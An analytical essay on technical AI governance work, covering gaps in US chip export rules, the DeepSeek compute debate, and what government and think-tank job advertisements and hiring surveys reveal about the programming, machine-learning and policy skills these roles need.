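At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They could repeat the training of Kimi K2, a Chinese model that took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, in just under four months, and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. TPP is a rate, so a customer below the limit can train a larger model by taking longer.

Companies will test other limits of the new rule. It adds up the computing power of data centres that are "linked", meaning that their operators run them as a unified whole, so a customer might try to rent from several unlinked ones. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. These can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre will need a way to tell which its customer is running.

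### Was the 2022 gap a mistake?

The best evidence that officials lacked some relevant knowledge is that they later corrected the rule. Shortly after the first version came out, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, set out its aims in a briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. She said the United States wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. A year later, her bureau judged that the A800 and chips like it were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted. Officials had apparently overestimated how much a cut in bandwidth would slow training, or underestimated how quickly Nvidia would make that cut.

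The people who wrote the 2022 rule clearly understood chips. They counted a chip that "is programmable to" exceed the bandwidth limit as exceeding it, so Nvidia couldn't slow the connection with software that a customer could remove. They specified how to count operations for artificial neurons, analog circuits and designs that use light. Their bandwidth limit counted data going to other chips but expressly excluded traffic to ordinary working memory, so they knew about memory bandwidth, though they may not have foreseen how much it would matter.

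There is also good evidence that officials kept the rule narrow on purpose. In the same briefing, Kendler said that the bureau had "scoped these measures narrowly" to minimize their impact on commerce, and that the limits were meant to catch only the most advanced chips then in existence. Both limits are at or just below the A100's specifications. In the rule, the bureau also invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope" was warranted, which suggests that officials did not think the limits were perfect.

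In the 2022 rule, the bandwidth condition also had the practical advantage of exempting gaming cards, which can have a lot of processing power but exchange data slowly. When the bureau removed the condition in 2023, the rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card sold mainly to people who play video games, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slower version with a TPP of about 4,700. I wouldn't call either choice an obvious blunder, because keeping the condition exempted some chips that were useful for training, while removing it restricted a product for hobbyists.

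The influence of lobbying is harder to assess. Nvidia earned a lot of money in China and had a strong reason to want a narrow rule, but neither the published rule nor Kendler's briefing shows that lobbying secured one. The formal comment period began only after the first restrictions had taken effect, so any earlier influence would have been informal. Outside pressure is easier to see in the case of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It was far more elaborate than the 2022 rule. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

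The H20 suggests that more expertise wouldn't have removed the basic difficulty. For the 2023 definition of TPP, Kendler credited the "tremendous help" of the bureau's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. Such committees include industry specialists. With their help the bureau wrote a precise formula, which Nvidia used to design a chip 1.3% below the limit. A precise limit is fair to exporters because they know exactly what they may sell, but it also lets them design products to fall just below it.

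Delay did at least as much damage as the original drafting. The A800 was public knowledge in November 2022, but the bureau didn't restrict it until October 2023. The cloud gap stayed open for more than 17 years after the advisory opinion. The department acted after what Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Technical staff might have warned earlier that renting chips would become a good substitute for owning them. But by April 2025, when a member of Congress introduced the bill on remote access, the problem was publicly known, and the remaining obstacles were political and legal.

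The 2022 gap looks mainly like a deliberate compromise, made worse by a misjudgement about bandwidth. To prevent that misjudgement, an adviser would have needed to know how chips share the work of training and to ask which of the two specifications Nvidia could change more cheaply. That takes ML literacy and some knowledge of hardware, but not the ability to code.

### DeepSeek and the value of compute

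In early 2025, a model that DeepSeek had trained on about 2,000 H800 chips alarmed Washington. Heim thinks the model was "fairly predictable" and that people who concluded that compute and export controls no longer mattered "freaked out in the wrong direction".

The 2,000 chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The model is therefore weak evidence about whether the tighter 2023 rule could work. If anything, it confirms that the 2022 rule let through chips good enough to train a leading model. The comparison with American companies was also misleading. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run. A company with 100,000 similar chips could in principle do the same amount of calculation in 28 hours, and could use any efficient methods DeepSeek published to train a larger model.

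Heim admits that he may be biased because he works on compute. The people he criticises were partly right, because better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as Anthropic's statement about its Claude models later showed. But they were wrong to conclude from one model needing less compute that compute gives no advantage.

DeepSeek is a good example of policymakers misreading a technical result, but it is hard to find a policy that resulted from the mistake. The government tightened the controls on the H20 in April 2025, a few months after the alarm, and reversed the decision in July amid trade negotiations with China and pressure from Nvidia.

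### An anecdote about fine-tuning

*Techies Wanted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that encourages technical people to go into policy, describes an influential policymaker who hadn't known that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train it. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the open release of certain models.

This is an anecdote, and the post labels it as one. The story is secondhand, and the post names neither the policymaker nor the source, so nobody can check what the policymaker believed before, what else they heard at the time, or whether they ever voted differently.

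The reasoning is at least plausible. If removing a model's safeguards cost as much as training the model, only a few rich companies could do it, and publishing the weights would be less risky. But cheap fine-tuning also means that a hospital or a small university can afford to adapt an open model. Another policymaker might have heard the same fact and become more supportive of open release. An adviser who explains only the risk gives a one-sided briefing, even though the fact is correct.

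### Policies that assumed tools nobody had

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it is more systematic to check whether policy documents could be carried out. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) does this for the EU's AI Act, two US documents (President Biden's executive order on AI and an earlier, non-binding "bill of rights") and two Chinese regulations. It finds that many of the provisions relied on tools that were immature or didn't exist.

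The EU and the United States both required developers to report very large training runs, but outsiders had no way to verify whether somebody was training a large model. This problem is still mostly unsolved. The European AI Office can now demand a company's records, which helps if the company is honest or afraid of a fine, but data centre operators still can't reliably recognise a customer who disguises a training run. The American rule of November 2026 exempts recommender systems, which requires a similar ability to tell workloads apart, and it relies largely on data centre operators to investigate their customers.

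The AI Act requires developers of the most consequential models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but in 2024 there were no evaluations at all for many of the risks. Governments and companies have since partly closed this gap by building many evaluations, including the British institute's simulated networks, but the tests still leave a lot of room for error.

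The executive order also asked developers to report how they protected their model weights. Reuel, Soder and colleagues note that preventing leaks had proved difficult. They mention weights with a hidden mark that would identify the leaker, and models that "self-destruct" when someone tries to misuse them, but consider neither idea ready for use. Security at the leading companies still probably wouldn't stop a capable state, so this gap remains open too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to the missing tools.

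A mismatch of this kind isn't always an error. The AI Act requires tests that reflect the "state of the art", meaning the best available methods, so the obligation becomes stricter as methods improve. Legislators sometimes demand things industry can't yet do because they want industry to work on them. Some rules can also be enforced without measurement. One of the Chinese regulations requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy" through their recommendation systems. No engineer could write a test for that, but a regulator with enough power can enforce it by telling a company what to take down.

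### Would other staff have done better?

To support their call for more expertise, Reuel, Soder and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Software called MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, hadn't fully understood the danger, and the software was classed as low-risk and didn't receive closer scrutiny.

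The case shows the danger of ignorance, even though the regulator had plenty of engineers. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed, according to the paper. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after its first safety assessment, and some of the regulator's key staff didn't know. Hiring more engineers helps little if the company doesn't tell them what has changed, or if they don't have time to look. Likewise, excellent evaluators are of little help to an AI regulator if they have no access to the model.

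Naming a product can be quicker than improving a definition. In April 2025, the government immediately stopped sales of the H20 by sending Nvidia a letter that named the chip. Its thresholds had failed to cover the H20 for a year and a half. But the letter also relied on technical limits, because it covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth, and Nvidia could still have designed a chip below those. Someone also had to notice that the H20 was worth restricting, and officials undid the restriction as easily as they had imposed it. A government can't run a whole export system by writing letters, because companies need to know the rules before they invest.

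These cases cannot show what would have happened if different people had been involved, because no policy was made twice. The closest comparison is between the two chip rules. The second was better, and the bureau thanked its technical committee for helping with it. But by then the bureau had also watched Nvidia sell the A800 for a year, and almost anyone would have seen the flaw in the first rule from that.

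The choice of cases also probably makes missing expertise look more important than it is. 80,000 Hours, *Techies Wanted* and Reuel, Soder and colleagues all argue for more technical people in policy, and they naturally cite failures that such people might have prevented. There is a bias in the other direction too, because a specialist who corrects a definition before it is published prevents the scandal that would have drawn attention to it. Geoffrey Irving's checks on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, for example, are known only because he later wrote about them.

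## What job advertisements ask for, role by role

Most case histories come from people who already want more technical staff in government. Job advertisements are less selective, because employers write them to fill a post and have to decide which skills to name. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and tags each posting with the main skills the job needs. Between March 2023 and March 2026, it listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security. Research was the most common tag, at 43%, followed by policy at 24.4%, software engineering at 20.7% and information security at 18.7%. (Many jobs have more than one tag.)

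The mix varies a lot between employers. In this table, "AI companies" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

| Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,654 | 43% | 24% | 21% |
| AI Security Institute (215) | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| Other public institutions (171) | 40% | 75% | 12% |
| AI companies (645) | 37% | 14% | 39% |
| Leadership posts at any employer (349) | 9% | 34% | 3% |

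More than half of the public-sector postings came from Britain's AI Security Institute, so the combined figures for government are misleading. Overall, 23.6% of public-sector jobs had a software engineering tag, but the share was 33% at the institute and 11.7% (20 of 171 jobs) at all other public bodies. Someone who wants to write code for a government therefore has few places to apply, and the institute is by far the largest.

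Only about ten of the 349 leadership posts had a software engineering tag. 80,000 Hours tags only the main skills, so few of the other employers were looking for a director who would spend much time writing code, though they may still have expected some knowledge of engineering.

### A larger count, mostly of corporate jobs

For *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) used 72 keywords to find 4,457,851 AI-related job postings in the United States from 2018 to 2023. They then searched these postings for 58 governance keywords, on subjects such as compliance, risk management and oversight. About 8% of the postings (367,439) matched.

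To find out which skills set these jobs apart, they calculated a *location quotient* for each group of skills. Economists normally use this measure to see whether an industry is concentrated in a region. Here it is:

share of governance postings that ask for the skill ÷ share of all postings that ask for it

The second share comes from about 39 million American postings of every kind. If 4% of governance postings list a skill and 1% of all postings do, the quotient is 4.0. A quotient above 1 means governance employers ask for the skill more often than employers in general.

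A skill can have a high quotient and still be rare. Suppose 60% of governance postings list communication skills, compared with 40% of all postings. The quotient is only 1.5. A specialised skill listed in 2% of governance postings and 0.2% of all postings would have a quotient of 10.

The same calculation can be applied to the tags on the 80,000 Hours board. Of the 890 policy jobs there, 414 (47%) also had a research tag, compared with 43% of all jobs on the board. The quotient is about 1.1, so policy jobs were only slightly more likely to have the tag than jobs overall. The tag also seems to cover research of any kind, so it doesn't show how many of these policy jobs involve experiments on AI models.

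Wiese and colleagues found that governance postings stood out for project management, communication, leadership, and regulatory and legal skills. Scientific and technical skills were less prominent than in a parallel set of postings on AI ethics. These results partly reflect how they chose the postings, since a search for terms like "compliance" and "stakeholder engagement" will find jobs that involve regulation and management.

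Most of the jobs also differ greatly from technical AI governance roles. Financial specialists had the highest share of postings with governance skills, and finance and insurance was the leading industry. A typical match might be a risk analyst at a bank who checks that a credit-scoring model complies with privacy law. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully separate people whose main job is AI governance from those who do a little of it alongside other work.

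The number of job postings indicates the size of the corporate field. By the early 2020s, more than 100,000 US postings a year asked for skills in AI ethics or governance, whereas the 80,000 Hours board lists about 1,200 AI safety and security jobs a year from all countries. A search for "AI governance" on an ordinary job site will probably return mostly compliance work.

### Testing models for a government

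Neither count shows how much machine learning a particular job requires, but individual advertisements often do. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) is among the most demanding. It advertised a post at the American testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The researcher would design and run studies of AI systems in businesses and government agencies.

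NIST wanted a scientist with research-level machine learning skills. Applicants needed an advanced understanding of generative AI and machine learning algorithms, experience evaluating AI systems, and a record of peer-reviewed publications. They couldn't use education to qualify, so a doctorate alone wouldn't have been enough. The advertisement didn't name a programming language, but the work included data analysis and building open-source tools. The scientist would also have to explain findings to "non-technical decision makers".

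The British AI Security Institute sometimes asks for less machine learning than one might expect. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, was for a team that studies how AI affects crime, trust in information and psychological wellbeing. Applicants had to write Python code that others could maintain, and to have experience in at least one of data engineering, machine learning engineering and web development. They also had to know enough about machine learning "to understand recent papers in the field", which is almost exactly ML literacy. A web developer who had never trained a model could therefore apply. The engineer might build a website where several people and AI systems play a game together, which mainly requires web development. Other projects involve evaluating models, and for those the engineer would soon need working ML skill.

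The institute's *Software Engineer* advertisement, for its platform team, requires applicants to write production-quality Python code but lists experience of fine-tuning or running language models as only desirable.

The European AI Office's requirements for "technology specialists" vary by sub-profile. The European Commission lists ten, and applicants need to fit only one of them or bring a similar mix of skills. One is for people who know about large-scale training, another is for people who know about chips and their supply chain, and a third is for security specialists who can protect model weights. The sociotechnical profile is for scientists who run surveys and experiments on AI's effects on society.

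The European Commission doesn't require its technology specialists to have a degree in a particular subject, and it treats knowledge of EU policy as an advantage rather than a requirement. A legal officer, by contrast, needs a law degree and at least two or three years of relevant work, depending on the degree, and must already know the legal problems that AI raises.

Some outside organisations advertise similar work. RAND, for example, has sought research associates to do both research and engineering on a team that evaluates AI capabilities.

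### Advising ministers and legislators

In its *Strategy Lead* advertisement, live in 2026, the AI Security Institute asked for "a seasoned Whitehall operator", meaning someone who knows how the central British civil service works. Applicants had to have advised ministers or senior officials directly. The technical requirement was to grasp complex material quickly and turn it into clear, accurate advice. Programming was not required, and a background in technology policy was only desirable.

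The examples of recent work are fairly technical for what may sound like an ordinary civil service job. One concerned reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking. An adviser would need to understand what the institute's testers do to computer systems and which of those actions might be illegal. They could learn this from the testers without being able to do the tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* is a less senior post in the same team as the research engineer. The institute wants someone who can follow "what a study is doing and why" without being a researcher, and says it isn't looking for a particular CV. The work includes getting ethical and legal approval for studies, managing deadlines, and briefing officials on the results.

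Some employers are willing to teach nearly all of the subject matter. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology did not require experience in either policy or AI for a junior post on transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). It looked for curiosity and an ability to see what developments in AI mean for policy.

The American centre also hires people who aren't programmers. It advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with leading AI companies. NIST required applicants to have experience negotiating formal agreements and serving "as a technical authority" on controversial questions at the technological frontier. The second requirement is puzzling for a social scientist unless someone can be a technical authority without doing the technical work. Interactional expertise, the fluency that Collins acquired by talking to physicists, would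 fit it well.

Congressional offices tend to be the least specific. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) describes the Texas congressman's search for a fellow with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Someone who has never worked on AI could therefore apply for a job that consists entirely of AI policy.

AI companies hire policy people too. Of their 645 postings on the 80,000 Hours board, 90 had a policy tag.

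### Researching chips and compute at a think tank

Think-tank researchers fall between the engineers and the policy advisers. In November 2025, RAND advertised for research scientists on technical AI policy, with salaries from $88,000 to $145,200. Their projects might include modelling the effects of export controls, forecasting AI capabilities, or tracking the construction of data centres and chip factories.

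Applicants needed either a master's degree or a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant work. The accepted subjects ranged from computer science and physics to public policy and China studies. Applicants had to know about areas such as AI chips and data centres, or be able to learn about them quickly. They also had to be able to explain complex technical topics and their consequences for policy.

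RAND's advertisement lists coding and data analysis as possible tasks but doesn't require experience of either. RAND prefers applicants who have built ML models, done quantitative modelling and worked with policymakers, but tells them that they don't need these preferred qualifications. It also accepts personal blog posts as a sign of interest in the subject, which helps people who have taught themselves.

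RAND's *AI Policy Resident* post is less open to beginners. It requires experience researching AI or technology policy and "demonstrated technical literacy in AI systems and computing infrastructure". The resident needs to understand what AI systems can and can't do, and the security risks of chips, models and data. An applicant with years of policy experience but no technical knowledge could probably apply for the first RAND post if they learned quickly, but not for this one.

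### Specialists who need little machine learning

In 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security advertised several export-control posts for engineers to analyse chips, encryption, lasers and other technologies. The duties also cover AI systems and model development, but the entry requirements are for general engineering rather than AI.

Most applicants would qualify with an engineering degree. Another route requires calculus and courses in five of seven areas, including fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and electrical circuits. An applicant with a computer science degree could qualify by working under professional engineers for at least a year or by passing an engineering licensing exam. A researcher who had trained leading AI models might not be eligible without qualifications like these.

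The bureau also requires a year's experience using engineering knowledge to analyse policy, which could be on AI or semiconductors, but also on gas turbines or hypersonic weapons. A good chip engineer who has never worked on policy may therefore have more trouble qualifying than one who has analysed policy but knows nothing about machine learning.

Security specialists are in greater demand, especially at the six AI companies. Information security was a main skill in 314 of the companies' 645 postings. That is 48.7%, or 2.6 times the share across the whole board. The six companies posted almost half of all the security jobs on the board. Only 129 of the 314 postings also had a software engineering tag, so security at these companies isn't just another kind of programming job. Some of the work may be fairly ordinary, such as controlling staff accounts, but the break-in at OpenAI showed that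 accounts can be the weak point.

80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could help reduce serious risks from AI, so it leaves out most sales and product jobs. The 48.7% therefore doesn't mean that half of the companies' staff work on security, but among the listed jobs, the companies advertised more in security than in research.

Governments and think tanks are recruiting security specialists too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement closed in July 2026. CAISI has sought specialists to evaluate how well AI models can hack, and the Department of Commerce has sought a computer engineer who knows about networks, encryption and cybersecurity. RAND advertised for a specialist to build software for testing AI models' cyber abilities and write policy briefs for readers without a technical background.

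The British institute has a separate post, *Security Strategy & Enablement Lead*, for someone who mainly connects the two groups. The role requires enough practical familiarity with AI and machine learning "to translate between security research and policy".

Biologists are another exception. CAISI advertised for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* who could use knowledge of biology to design tests of language models. If a model gives instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the evaluator has to know whether they would work, but someone else can run the model.

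The same sentence about "a severe shortage of candidates" appears in NIST's notices for the cyber evaluation post and for the social scientist who would manage partnerships. It comes with the legal authority that lets the agency hire through a faster procedure, so it is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds.

### The roles compared

Employers rarely use terms like "working ML skill", so the third column is an interpretation of their wording. "None stated" means only that the employer doesn't explicitly ask for the skill.

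| Role | Programming | ML knowledge | Quantitative work | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, CAISI | Data analysis and tools | Research-level | Designing studies, analysing results | Required |
| Research engineer, British institute | Python required | Literacy to apply, working skill for some projects | Experiments and data | Strong spoken communication |
| Platform engineer, British institute | Production code required | Desirable | None stated | Good writing and speaking |
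| Technology specialist, EU AI Office | Depends on sub-profile | Depends on sub-profile | Evaluations or forecasts in some sub-profiles | Listed as a personal quality |
| Technical policy researcher, RAND | Some tasks | Literacy, mainly about chips and data centres, or the ability to learn fast | Modelling preferred | Required |
| Security resident, RAND | Builds testing software | Working skill for testing models | None stated | Writes policy briefs |
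| Export-control engineer, US | None stated | None required | Analysis of technical specifications | Required |
| Strategy lead, British institute | None | Able to grasp technical material | None stated | Central to the job |
| Delivery adviser, British institute | None | Enough to follow a study | None stated | Required |
| Partnerships manager, CAISI | None | "Technical authority", without details | None stated | With technical and non-technical people |
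| Fellow in Congress | None stated | AI expertise is one of three options | None stated | Implied by the job |

Employers clearly require programming from people who build tests or the systems that run them, but seldom from anyone else. The machine learning knowledge they require varies more gradually from role to role, and several employers would accept literacy in the subject or the ability to acquire it.

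Technical jobs vary separately in how much coding and how much machine learning they require. A platform engineer writes code all day but may know little about how models learn, while an export-control engineer could spend a career on technical questions without writing code or working on machine learning. Someone deciding what to study should probably start from the kind of job they want, because a year spent learning to train models would help much more with the CAISI research post than with export control.

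Nearly every employer asks for communication skills, but that is true of most office jobs. The European Commission's profiles for technology specialists, legal officers and paralegals all use the same phrase about translating complex technical ideas into clear language, which suggests that it was copied from one profile to the next. More specific descriptions are better evidence of what a role involves. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a senior export-control engineer as answering detailed questions from federal agencies, industry and the public.

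Explanation is the main task in at least one post. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness* had to help government decision makers prepare for much more advanced AI. The advertised salary went up to £135,000, about twice the maximum for the strategy lead. Its team also does technical research, so the higher pay may partly reflect technical knowledge.

Some of the strictest requirements concern citizenship and security clearance rather than skill. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The American export-control engineers must be US citizens and obtain a top-secret clearance. Staff at the European AI Office must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of a second EU language.

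### What employers test and pay for

The tests an employer gives applicants are a better guide to which skills matter than its job advertisement, because testing takes staff time and listing another skill takes almost no effort.

For technical jobs, the UK's AI Security Institute uses one or two skills assessments, such as technical interviews and take-home coding tests, followed by two to four interviews. Applicants for other jobs have a similar number of interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

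Applicants for the strategy lead post had to write a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on a current AI issue. The institute encouraged them to use AI, but at the interview they had to explain their judgements and say which model they had used and what they had asked it. The assessors wanted to see whether applicants could explain technical details to a non-expert and put them in a political context, and the task tests this fairly directly. Allowing AI also makes sense, because a language model can write two fluent pages for anyone and interviewers learn more by asking applicants why they left something out.

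In its advertisement for a research scientist, NIST invited applicants to answer four questions and required them to certify that they hadn't used AI. The answers were optional, and NIST said it wouldn't score them.

RAND requires a writing sample from applicants for technical policy researcher roles, while a code sample is optional. Applicants who have mostly built models and have no suitable writing sample can instead send a short written summary of what they built.

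Other employers test communication less directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a structured interview and lists engineering, technical credibility, strategic thinking, and planning and evaluation as the competencies for its technical assessment. Explaining things to others isn't on that list, although it is part of the required experience. Candidates for the European AI Office may have to attend an interview and take a computer-based multiple-choice test, which can't show whether they can explain a compute threshold to a commissioner.

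The lowest grade of research engineer at the British institute starts at £65,000, which is £5 more than the top of the strategy lead's range. That includes a £25,150 allowance for technical staff, which rises to £70,395 at the highest grade, almost as much as the base salary. The institute calculates pension contributions only on the base salary, which narrows the gap between the two roles a little. The government evidently finds it hard to hire engineers at normal civil service rates, presumably because AI companies pay far more. Few private employers compete for people who know how Whitehall works, so the difference in pay doesn't mean the government considers engineering more important than advising ministers.

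### Where advertisements mislead

Employers often ask for more than they need. RAND's remark about its preferred qualifications is one example, and another is the British institute's encouragement to motivated software engineers to apply even if they don't meet all the criteria. An advertisement can't show how flexible the employer would be, so someone who lacks one of five required skills might have a good chance at one organisation and none at another.

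Advertisements can also leave out skills that a job requires. None of the policy advertisements in the table mentions statistics or estimation, but the strategy lead at the British institute is responsible for advice to ministers on AI security, which will sometimes depend on the results of model evaluations. An adviser who thinks that a score of 0 out of 50 proves a model harmless could meet every written criterion for the job. Perhaps the institute expects the technical staff to catch such errors, or assumes that anyone who can understand complex material is comfortable with numbers. Either way, the omission is poor evidence that quantitative grounding is unnecessary.

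Many jobs are never advertised. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that most of the AI jobs it listed were for people with one to nine years of experience. It adds that employers may often not advertise senior posts, even when they want to hire experienced people. If a think tank approaches a former official directly to lead its work on export controls, counts of job advertisements will miss that job. The figures for leadership roles are therefore probably the least reliable, and they may understate the demand for policy experience.

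Counting postings is also different from counting jobs. The European Commission's call covers about 40 posts, depending on its budget, but a job board may list it only once. Another employer may advertise a single post several times because nobody suitable applied, and would then affect the percentages more than the Commission.

Finally, the 80,000 Hours board reflects the organisation's own position and judgement. It is a non-profit that works closely with other non-profits, so it may find their jobs more easily than those in government departments or companies. It has also become better at finding jobs, which may explain some of the rise in average AI postings from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Larger errors are likely in the comparison between types of employer, because the 11.7% figure for public institutions can leave out jobs that a ministry advertises only on its own website.

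## What people who hire say in surveys and interviews

People who hire for technical governance disagree about which skills are hard to find, something job advertisements don't show. Some say there are too few technical people, and others say there are too few people with policy experience.

In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in governance. A few months earlier, it had reported which applicants 38 leaders of AI safety organisations found hardest to hire, and that list included policy experience but not technical skill. The difference matters to a programmer deciding whether to spend a year learning to test models or working in a congressional office.

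### The case that policy experience is scarcer

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed leaders in 2025, and Barnes summarised the results that September in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, *Survey results*. The leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the AI field. For policy jobs, one to three years of experience seemed to be plenty, and this included reading a lot and contributing to public consultations as well as legal work. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, talented people or those with a few years in a relevant skill could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship.

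The newsletter gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 38 leaders mentioned policy experience. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) republishes the summary without adding figures.

In their remark about short courses, the leaders may have meant only that newcomers can quickly learn what the field is worried about, which is less than ML literacy. The course they recommended most often comes from BlueDot, a training organisation whose free introductory course takes 30 hours and covers the risks of AI. Someone who has finished it can probably follow a meeting about compute thresholds, but may not know that a model that fails 50 tests in a row could still have a 6% success rate.

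The most detailed account of what governance applicants lack comes from MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They worked at AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, funders and government bodies. The main gap they saw in governance was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. They said many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulators can do.

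Textbooks cover some of this, but interviewees said that much of what matters can't be learned by reading, such as when to raise an issue and how to work with people from both parties. They recommended placing people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more useful than having them write policy papers on their own. They also said that governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts, both in meetings and in writing. The ability to get along with opponents and compromise often distinguished successful candidates from equally good analysts.

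Teichman acknowledges that most of the interviews were about technical safety research and fewer were about governance, and he describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Still, the finding is a little more credible coming from MATS than from a school of public policy, because MATS mainly trains technical researchers and has no obvious reason to say that technical training leaves people unprepared for government.

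BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers and got a similar answer for senior jobs. In its article *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the typical policy lead has worked directly with government, knows people in policy, and has turned complex technical research into memos that officials can act on. The profile doesn't include programming or machine learning, though writing those memos requires understanding the research. BlueDot combined several organisations' wishes into this profile and presents it as illustrative. The article also ends by advertising BlueDot's course.

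The cloud loophole shows why this kind of knowledge could be the harder part. A technical analyst could see the gap, but only someone who knew the Commerce Department's powers would see that the department could narrow it without a new law. An analyst who didn't know this might have spent the year trying to persuade senators to pass one.

### The case that technical people are scarcer

80,000 Hours argues in its review that most policy organisations have too few people who can follow AI research, understand how chips are produced and supplied, or assess a model evaluation report. It says such jobs far outnumber the people qualified for them. As a result, a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, though its holder may think it unremarkable. A single widely read analysis of a technical policy question can establish someone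 as a credible voice.

The 80,000 Hours review gives no figures to support these claims. 80,000 Hours consulted several experts but doesn't report how many jobs were open or how many qualified people applied. It also treats political skill as equal in importance to technical skill in policy work, and considers experience in both ideal but not required.

*Techies Wanted* goes further, arguing that most of these roles require neither a long political background nor unusually good social skills. Its evidence is again anecdotal. The post describes influential AI policymakers who didn't know what "open sourcing" a model meant, or that companies were trying to build AI agents. Agents have since become common, and most such policymakers have presumably heard of them by now.

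A better argument for technical scarcity than anecdotes is that nearly everyone in a government office already knows how government works. Another person with policy experience adds to what the office already has, while the first person with a technical background can answer questions that nobody else there can. Even modest technical knowledge could be worth a lot, because the alternative is often to ask a company that has an interest in the answer.

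Some evidence for this comes from outside the AI safety field. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, studied how agencies buy AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, and examined 13 purchases in detail. Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made buying AI harder.

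At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help process benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare the bids because it had too little technical expertise. At Homeland Security, officials buying a system to detect unusual network activity couldn't get enough time from data scientists and security specialists, which delayed their work. Army officials told the auditors that government buyers often underestimate the total cost of AI because they consider only training the model and forget the computers needed to run it. Buyers can avoid that mistake with some ML literacy and basic arithmetic, even if they can't program.

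The agreement among the five agencies partly reflects GAO's method, which was to pick out problems that most of them had raised and then check whether the others had them too. This produced six problem areas common to all five agencies, which GAO didn't rank. Another of the six was ownership of data and intellectual property. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, held a two-day meeting about it with lawyers and contract staff, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses. So the agencies were short of both technical experts and people who knew how to write a contract for AI. These officials buy software, so their needs may differ from those of officials who regulate it.

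The nearest equivalent for legislators' offices is a late-2023 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises Congress on how to run itself. Of the more than 2,700 staff invited, 138 (5%) responded. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 84% of respondents thought it very important for staff to have adequate knowledge and skills, and that 54% were satisfied with the current level. With so few responses and no separate published figures for technical knowledge, the survey suggests at most that many offices feel short of some kind of expertise.

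### Employers notice the half their applicants lack

The two sides are partly talking about different employers. The 80,000 Hours survey, the MATS interviews and BlueDot's conversations mostly covered AI safety organisations, which attract many people from computer science. GAO talked to government departments, where most staff know the institution well, so the two groups probably have different shortages. There is some sign of this in the 80,000 Hours survey, where European citizens who know the AI field were also hard to find. Only EU citizens can work at the European AI Office, so the office may find it harder to recruit people who know AI than people who know EU institutions.

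This explanation is incomplete, since 80,000 Hours says that policy organisations in general, including think tanks that hire from the same circles as the safety organisations, lack technical people.

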